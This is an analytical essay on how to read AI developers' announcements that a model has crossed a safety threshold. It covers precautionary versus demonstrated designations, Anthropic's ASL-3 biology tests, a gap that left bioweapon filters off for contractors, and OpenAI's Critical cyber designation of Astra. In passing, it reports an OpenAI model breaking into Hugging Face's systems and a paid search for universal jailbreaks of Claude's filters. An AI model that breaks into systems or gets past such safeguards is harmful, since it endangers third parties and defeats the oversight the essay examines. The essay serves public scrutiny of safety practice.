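# How Outsiders Should Read AI Developers' Announcements That a Model Has Crossed a Safety Threshold

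## What it means to announce that a model has crossed a safety threshold

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The companies began this voluntarily, but law has started to address the same practices. In 2026 OpenAI published a second document to show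 how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The frameworks of the three largest developers cover a few abilities: help with chemical or biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The last worries people because a company whose models do its research could soon have much stronger models. Google DeepMind's framework also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Since May 2025, several developers have announced that a model reached one of the levels in their framework, or that they could not rule this out. The announcement may be a blog post, a line in a technical document or, as with Anthropic in November 2026, a sentence in a stock-market filing.

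### From test to tier

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually explicit about the steps for setting a threshold. Staff sketch the main routes by which a model could contribute to severe harm, then identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need on each route. That set is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger protection.

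The company then tests the model with software tools and extra computing time, since an attacker might use the same and a test without them would understate what the model can do. The company also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the capability threshold, because a model can improve between one full assessment and the next. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff, sometimes with outside experts, judge how close it is to the capability threshold. They may decide to add protections, or they may decide that the model is still a long way off and move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

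If the company concludes that the model is at or above the threshold, it assigns the model a risk tier, a label that brings safeguards with it. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others govern use through refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, identity checks and limits on access. For models at its higher levels, Google DeepMind also wants a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must accept before release. For threats of misuse, the rules on filters and monitoring apply to release outside the company, not to use by its own staff.

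OpenAI's decisions pass through a similar chain of people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the general arrangement as self-assignment, which is fast but lacks independent verification. A designation, the decision to place a model in a tier, is therefore better understood as an executive decision informed by test results. Two companies with the same results could decide differently, and so could one company in different months.

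It also matters whether a rule requires proof that a model has a dangerous ability or proof that it lacks one. Under the spring 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). A model could therefore land in the higher tier because nobody could show that it lacked a dangerous ability, even if nobody had shown that it had one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated research, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was getting more difficult and took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

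Outsiders see the results in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and reports the developer's tests and safety decisions for it. A risk report, which so far is an Anthropic format, periodically assesses the risk from all the company's models and is published with redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the interval is three to six months. For Gemini 4 Argon, its newest large model, Google instead issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, by Mowshowitz's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

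### What each developer calls its tiers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use different terms, and the first two changed theirs in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and now works mainly with named thresholds, but it keeps ASL-3 as the name for a set of protections. Google DeepMind added a lower level in April. OpenAI's labels date from April 2025, but the company is rewriting its framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in August in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

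| Developer and framework | Names in use | What the label brings | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version of May 2026) | CB-1 and CB-2, for help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons; an automated-research threshold | ASL-3 protections across its models; no automatic halt to training | System card; risk report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025, under revision) | High, then Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | System card |
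| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level (significant harm), then Critical Capability Level (severe harm) | A review of remaining risk before release; at the Critical level, a safety case and a recommended level of security for the weights | Model card; safety and security report |

"Critical" is the word most likely to mislead, because developers define it differently. At OpenAI it is the top tier, which in cybersecurity means a model that, with little or no human guidance, can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-defended targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At Google DeepMind, a model reaches the Critical level in cyber if it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, so a model that is very good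 at assisting human hackers could qualify.

The label can also commit a developer to less than it seems to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time of the April 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models. The company had promised safeguards during development without saying which ones.

### Three things an outsider can learn

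An announcement gives information about what the model can do, what the developer will now do, and what its rivals will probably be able to do before long. These are best considered separately, because the same announcement can give useful information about one and almost none about another.

The claim about what a model can do gets the most attention, but it is often the least certain part of an announcement. OpenAI's first statement about Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, is an example. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, stated that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Help Net Security noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Readers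 learned that OpenAI's tests no longer gave it grounds for reassurance, which is useful information but a much weaker claim than "Astra can break into well-defended systems".

Sometimes the announcement is about the developer's expected progress rather than any existing model. In its filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met its automated-research threshold, basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter piece, that both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic defines the threshold as AI that compresses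 two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It counts progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers, so no test of a single model could settle whether the threshold has been met. Google DeepMind likewise reserves the right to judge its own research thresholds partly from how fast its work is going.

What the developer will do next is easier to check. After the August 7 statement, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test the model's cyber abilities before release. By August 18, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had gone further. The Free Press Journal reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the largest planned run of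 that kind. These steps were partly a response to a separate incident, in which another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, pauses and access limits hold a developer back, and outsiders can watch whether they happen.

Outsiders should still read the measures themselves rather than infer them from the tier, because a tier commits a company only to what its framework contains at the time. Anthropic's February rewrite of its framework removed the promise to halt training automatically when adequate safeguards were not ready (TuttoTech, *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza*, 2026). Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action and does not treat it as a set of commitments.

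The third kind of information concerns other developers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August of the need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. Less than two months after the first Astra statement, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders because of its cyber abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This fits the idea that one developer's crossing foreshadows another's, although Google's caution does not prove that Argon matches Astra.

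The announcements are less clear on automated research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists as its first finding on the subject that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Anthropic made its determination a month later. Either the companies have reached different stages or they are measuring different things, and an outsider can't tell which from the announcements.

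When Google DeepMind decides whether its protections are good enough, it may take into account that a rival already offers a similar model with weaker protections, reasoning that its own release then adds little risk. News that rivals have caught up may therefore be a reason to expect looser safeguards as well as more capable models.

### Who is listening, and what they might decide

Most people who act on these announcements work outside the companies and decide how to use money, staff or political capital. A foundation that funds hospital software security has to decide whether to bring forward next year's grants when it hears that a model may be able to find unknown flaws by itself. A research nonprofit might consider dropping a three-year project on the assumption that AI systems will do the same research within a year.

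An evaluator such as METR has to decide where to assign a small staff. METR spent part of 2026 reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

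Governments must decide whether to ask for access to a model before its public release. Google said it was taking part in a voluntary American process of that kind with Argon. Governments may soon also have to decide whether to put thresholds into law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the standards. A campaign group must decide whether to launch its petition this week, while newspapers are covering the announcement, or save its volunteers for a vote in the legislature.

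All of these readers can use an announcement as evidence or as a trigger, and it is easy to confuse the two. As evidence, an announcement shifts an estimate by an amount that depends on how likely the company was to make the same announcement if the model lacked the capability. An organization that uses the announcement as a trigger has decided in advance to change what it does when the announcement comes, whatever its estimate is at the time.

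How much an announcement reveals about a model's capabilities doesn't determine whether it triggers a commitment. Someone who read METR's review on November 5 already knew that an outside body with unusual access thought an earlier crossing plausible, so Anthropic's determination five days later should have changed that reader's estimate of current capabilities only a little. But if the same reader had promised a board to revisit its strategy on the day Anthropic formally declared the threshold met, the promise came due on November 10. The August 7 statement about Astra was some evidence about the model, but an organization whose written trigger was "OpenAI places a model in its Critical tier" had no reason to act yet, because OpenAI hadn't done so.

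An organization that ties its strategy to a developer's announcement avoids a long internal argument about when to act, because the announcement is public and dated. But it also takes on the developer's uncertainty about the model's risk and lets the developer choose the date. TuttoTech reports Anthropic's view that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made thresholds hard to use as bright lines for building public agreement.

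Whatever an organization uses the announcement for, it needs to know the developer's basis for the designation. A precautionary designation means the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, as when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. A demonstrated designation means tests showed the capability, as when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in the Critical tier in September 2026. An expected designation means the developer forecasts a crossing, as Anthropic did in November.

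## Announcements made as a precaution

A developer that makes a precautionary designation must choose safeguards before it knows whether the model is dangerous. It can put stricter safeguards on a model that may not need them, or release the model under ordinary protections that may be inadequate. Standard decision theory can be used to compare these options and show how low the probability of danger can be and still justify the announcement.

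### The probability at which caution pays

Let p be the developer's probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Let F be the loss from needless safeguards, meaning the computing power that filters use, the honest customers' questions they block, and the staff time. Let M be the expected harm from a missed crossing, in which a dangerous model is released with weak protections.

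If the developer designates the model, it wastes F only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, it suffers M only if the model is above the threshold, so its expected loss is p × M. Safeguards that a dangerous model really needs don't count as a loss. Designation is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M). The developer should therefore designate the model whenever p is greater than

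p* = F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that F is 1 and M is 9, then p* is 1/10, or 10%. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 from designating the model and 1.8 from keeping it in the lower tier. At 5%, the losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so a sensible developer would keep it in the lower tier. A reader who knows these values and trusts the developer to follow the rule learns from the designation only that the developer thinks the probability of a crossing is at least 10%, which could mean 12% or 90%.

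The result depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs the same as a false alarm, p* is 50%, and if it costs 99 times as much, p* is 1%. For biological weapons the ratio could be very high. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same arithmetic, a chance of one in ten thousand would mean billions a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was on that scale when it made its first precautionary designation, at over $2 billion according to Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. But most of the damage from such an event would fall on other people, and a developer that counted only its own losses would arrive at a higher p*.

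The rule models a careful developer and doesn't describe any company's actual procedure, but it helps explain some of what companies do. For example, once a company has built its filters, putting them on the next model costs little more than running them, so F falls and p* falls with it. The first precautionary designation in a field is therefore likely to require stronger suspicion than the fifth.

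### How Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 didn't mention probabilities, but it required the company to show that a model was well below a threshold, which put the burden of proof where a low p* would. Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2023.

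When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below the threshold for ordinary protections, though the model had done somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for weapons work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic decided after that launch to put its next most advanced model under stricter protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running and improving them.

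If Anthropic was already planning to protect its next top model, it would probably have made the announcement even if Claude Opus 4 had been only modestly better, so the designation is weaker evidence of a large improvement. The reasons Anthropic gave also lower p*, because practice has value even if the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary. If practice recovers half of F in the example above, p* falls from 10% to about 5%.

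Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 partly because of its test results. It reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also explained that evaluating a model takes longer as it gets close to a threshold, and that it had not finished evaluating Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with it, stayed under the ordinary protections.

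Anthropic's testing team wrote a report on both models, and a separate internal team criticized it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and its chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic had tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including versions without safety training. Some versions did better on the weapons tests and others on the tests of cyberattack or autonomy, so the company gave the decision-makers the scores of every version, which it called a conservative approach.

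Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", adding that the company felt the model was close enough that it couldn't rule the risk out. But in the same interview he said that a user could try to make something like COVID and that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. A reader who remembered only the second remark would think the company was making a much stronger claim than it was.

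### What the biology tests found

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is meant to establish that a model is below a threshold. If the model does badly, the company can stop worrying about that ability for now. A rule-in test is meant to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, so it has a higher bar and usually requires human volunteers. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The table lists the main biology tests for the ASL-3 threshold.

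| Test | What happened | Cut-off | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources; others also had Claude with its safeguards removed | Up to 2.8 times the internet-only score: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 63% against 25%, or 2.53 times |
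| Long virology tasks | Claude worked through two multi-step tasks in acquiring a pathogen, including design work and laboratory protocols | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in. Between: more testing | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions about laboratory virology, many with images, where the model had to pick every correct answer and no wrong one | Average score of expert virologists, 22.1% | Above the cut-off |
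| Weapons knowledge | 33 questions written and graded by specialists | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | Designing DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and also get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | At least one design that does both | None |
| LAB-Bench | Four sets of questions on practical biology skills | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

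Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the models for three days. They had no numerical cut-off. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

Anthropic's cut-offs alone gave mixed results for Opus 4. The model was below the line on weapons knowledge, evading DNA screening and LAB-Bench. It was above the rule-in line on one virology task and in the middle zone on the other. In the planning trial it scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. This was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3.

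The numbers in that trial were also very imprecise. Anthropic gave both the 25% and the 63% a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Depending on where the true averages fall within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, which is from harmless to well past the upper cut-off. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so even the best-assisted plans would have failed as written. The trial also tested written plans, which Anthropic considers a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt than laboratory work.

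Sonnet 4 shows how much judgment the decision involved. It scored 1.70 times the control group in the planning trial, well within the acceptable range. But its scores of 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks were in the range where Anthropic's rule called for more testing, and it beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, as Sonnet 3.7 had. Anthropic considered the results together rather than relying on any one cut-off, and kept Sonnet 4 under ordinary protections because its overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7 was modest.

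Within weeks, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight developers for the research institute Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that Anthropic published more than any other company, with ten tests for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but that a reader could still do little more than trust the developer. They could not tell where the cut-offs in the planning trial came from. One cut-off looked impossible to reach because it was five times a control score of 25%, or 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%.

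They mainly argue that a good score on biology questions has unclear implications, because answering questions leaves out most of what makes building a weapon hard. A bad score is decent evidence that a model can't help much. Skeptics point to the hand skills that people acquire only by doing experiments, and to the need for an equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that both objections had some force and that the developers' tests hardly addressed them. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon.

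They also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. This is consistent, because by the logic of p* the designation was reasonable unless the tests made a crossing very unlikely, and weak tests usually can't do that.

In May 2025, the tests also covered less than the "ASL-3" label did. The threshold included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and left nuclear and radiological testing to the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, whose results Anthropic does not publish. The new filters covered only biological weapons at first, so in practice the label was about biology.

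### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Later documents suggest that Anthropic stopped trying to settle whether the model had passed it. In August, the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, on an updated version of the model, put the tests for ruling out the next level, ASL-4, first in its biology results and listed the ASL-3 tests as additional. In a later account, Anthropic still described its decision to apply the protections as precautionary.

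Anthropic returned to Opus 4 in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). Passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) describe Opus 4 as well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic added that the safeguards on models of that generation were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. This settles something about experts, but not whether Opus 4 could significantly help a novice, which was the ASL-3 question.

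Developers have an ordinary reason not to settle whether a model announced as a precaution had really crossed the threshold: a test is worth running if its result could change a decision. Later testing of Opus 4 could hardly have done so, because Anthropic had already built the protections, customers were used to them, and stronger models that would need them more were on the way. A finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold would have let the company remove the filters from an aging model, but little else. Without that result, however, the public could not learn whether the first designation was a false alarm.

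By September 2026 Anthropic had extended its "cannot rule out" argument from novices to experts. The company wrote that it could no longer give the assurance about sophisticated users for its current models that it gave for Opus 4, so it restricted a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

### Eleven months without filters

When Anthropic made the designation in May 2025, it also made a claim about its safeguards, and that claim has been tested harder. The new protections included filters called Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all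 the protections. Perrigo reported that they had found one by launch, that Anthropic fixed it, and that the finder received $25,000. The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief copying such a large file would take long enough to be noticed.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the filters had not covered everyone. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude to help train it. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations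 with the model, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so people reviewing flagged conversations would not have seen these conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even a CB-1 attacker, someone seeking help with a known weapon, and that such a person could probably have been hired.

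Anthropic used one of its own models to review the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company had fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. As Mowshowitz reads the risk report, Anthropic worried mainly that there might be other gaps like it, and he agreed with that emphasis. He also noted a smaller case in the same report, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

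The people paid to find jailbreaks could not have discovered the contractor gap, because it was not in the public product they were attacking. Journalists and customers could not have discovered it either. Anthropic had disclosed in 2025 that some vetted organizations would be exempt from the filters but still monitored, whereas the contractors had neither filters nor monitoring. Outsiders learned of this fifteen months after the announcement, and only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

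An announcement that a model is under a given tier's safeguards is therefore good evidence that the developer has built them and applied them to its main product, but weak evidence that they cover every way of accessing the model. An outsider who depends on the safeguards, such as a biosecurity funder deciding whether the problem is under control, should ask which users are exempt from them, whether anyone reviews the exempt traffic, and who outside the company has checked them.

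The gap also affects the decision rule. If safeguards prevent only a share s of the harm M from a missed crossing, designating the model avoids s × M instead of M, and the threshold probability p* becomes F / (F + s × M). With the earlier values of F and M and safeguards that stop half the harm, p* rises from 10% to about 18%. Imperfect safeguards therefore weaken the case for precaution somewhat, and they make it much less safe to assume that a designated model is contained.

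### OpenAI's High designations and Google DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI adopted similar reasoning in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, when it decided to treat its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI defines High in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said that it did not have definitive evidence that the system could do this, but that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as High in that field. OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence of a crossing and could not rule one out. In its first notice on Astra, six months later, OpenAI used similar words about the Critical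 tier.

The wording is close to Anthropic's, but the evidence behind it was not necessarily the same. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credited only Anthropic with a controlled trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer that relies on question sets will reach "cannot rule out" sooner, because models already get top scores on most of them.

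The same words can also imply different probabilities in different fields. Filters against biological weapons affect few legitimate users, since most people have no reason to ask how to grow dangerous viruses. In cybersecurity, defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Needless safeguards there turn away legitimate customers and may leave software less secure. If F is three times as high and M stays at 9, p* rises from 10% to 25%. A precautionary designation in cybersecurity may therefore reflect stronger suspicion than one in biology. This is a guess about how companies weigh these harms, and they have not published the figures that would confirm it.

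Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold below the level that counts as a crossing, so an alert does not mean that Google has placed a model at that level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and later that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, had reached it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

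Google DeepMind helps readers by distinguishing between a model that is getting close to a threshold and one it treats as having crossed it, while Anthropic and OpenAI often use one label for both. A Google alert also commits the company to less. It may lead only to a higher alert threshold, whereas Anthropic's May 2025 rule required the full set of ASL-3 protections until the company could show that they were unnecessary. Readers comparing the companies should not treat a Google alert as equivalent to ASL-3, or assume that Google is less concerned because it announced an alert rather than a tier.

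### Whether precaution empties the label

Developers have two reasons for precaution besides the unequal consequences of being wrong. Protections take months to build and longer to get right, as the contractor gap shows, so a company that waits for proof will first run its safeguards on a model it already knows is dangerous. Testing also slows down near a threshold, when the developer most wants to release the model. A company that had to choose between finishing its tests and meeting its launch date would be under pressure to finish quickly and find nothing. Designating the model as a precaution lets the company release it on time with the stricter safeguards in place.

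The burden of proof also affects the quality of the tests. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little, because a finding of danger creates obstacles for them. That incentive is strongest when a framework requires safeguards only after a crossing is proven, since a company that doesn't test for a crossing won't find one. If the company must instead prove that the model is below the threshold, skimping on tests no longer helps it, because a convincing test is the easiest way to return to ordinary protections.

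The objection is that a label applied whenever nobody can rule out a danger soon stops distinguishing between models. A model that the developer thinks is 10% likely to have crossed the threshold gets the same label as one it thinks is 95% likely to have crossed it. Worse, a developer may apply the label out of ignorance alone. Once models reach the top scores on the available question sets, the developer can no longer rule anything out, so every later model gets the label regardless of what it can do. As precautionary announcements become routine, each one should change a reader's estimate less. A reader learns almost nothing from the tenth, and may pay less attention when a company eventually announces a crossing that it has demonstrated.

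The objection is partly right. It is weakest for the first designation, because the label did separate models then. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out on the same day, and only Opus 4 got ASL-3. The objection is strongest once the label becomes the default. It doesn't apply to the safeguards, which protect the public equally well whether the developer was 10% sure or certain that the model had crossed the threshold. The label does become less informative, but developers could fix much of that with little effort.

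Developers could state the probability behind a designation, even as a rough range, so that readers don't have to infer it. They could distinguish models that are near a threshold from models that have crossed it, as Google DeepMind does. They could also set a date for settling a provisional status. If Anthropic had promised in May 2025 to publish a finding on Opus 4 within a year, outsiders would now know whether the first ASL-3 designation was a correct warning or a false alarm, and could use that to judge the later ones. Such a finding might have been hard to reach with the available tests, but a statement that the tests still could not settle the question would also have been worth publishing.

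## Announcements that rest on demonstrated capability

Anthropic has never published a finding on whether Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold, but OpenAI did publish one on Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and 25 days later, on September 1, it announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI published much of the evidence for the second statement, so readers can compare that evidence with the company's own definition of Critical and judge, in hindsight, how informative the first statement was.

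### From August 7 to September 3

On the day of the first statement, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and that it had informed the White House of the delay. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. But Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported a post in which Altman said the company was working to make Astra generally available and did not want to keep powerful models for a chosen few.

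On August 18, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, called Astra the first model the company was designating at this level. It also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to get it in the following days. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the widely released version will review code for security problems and write fixes, but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a demonstration attack. OpenAI limited the stronger functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak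 Blue, one of its access programs. The company's main benchmark charts show Astra's capabilities with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers get a less capable version than the one in the charts.

### What Critical requires

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defenses. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

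OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, though its plain-language summary follows the first. The summary, in the *Safety overview* (2026) published with the model, is easier to satisfy than the definition. It describes a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which could be true even if a person intervened quite often. It also leaves out "all severity levels" and "critical", and adds that the model needs "the right tools and access". Most press reports repeated the summary, so a reader who wants to check the designation has to go back to the framework.

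### The perfect score and the fresh test

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench got the most attention. This public test is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the fix, and must produce a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a flaw earns full marks if one of five attempts succeeds completely, so a model could fail four of its five attempts at every flaw and still score 100%. The test also uses V8 by itself, without the rest of the browser's defenses.

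OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra may have read about these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling and using a different flaw published in 2024. This still takes skill, but it doesn't show that the model can exploit an unknown flaw.

The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model, which it had rated High. During this test Astra also found two flaws that nobody had asked it to look for and that the maintainers did not know about, and it used them in its exploits. Astra could not have memorized those two flaws, so they are better evidence that it meets the Critical definition than the perfect score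 is.

Four other tests in the system card give figures for both models.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code; best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
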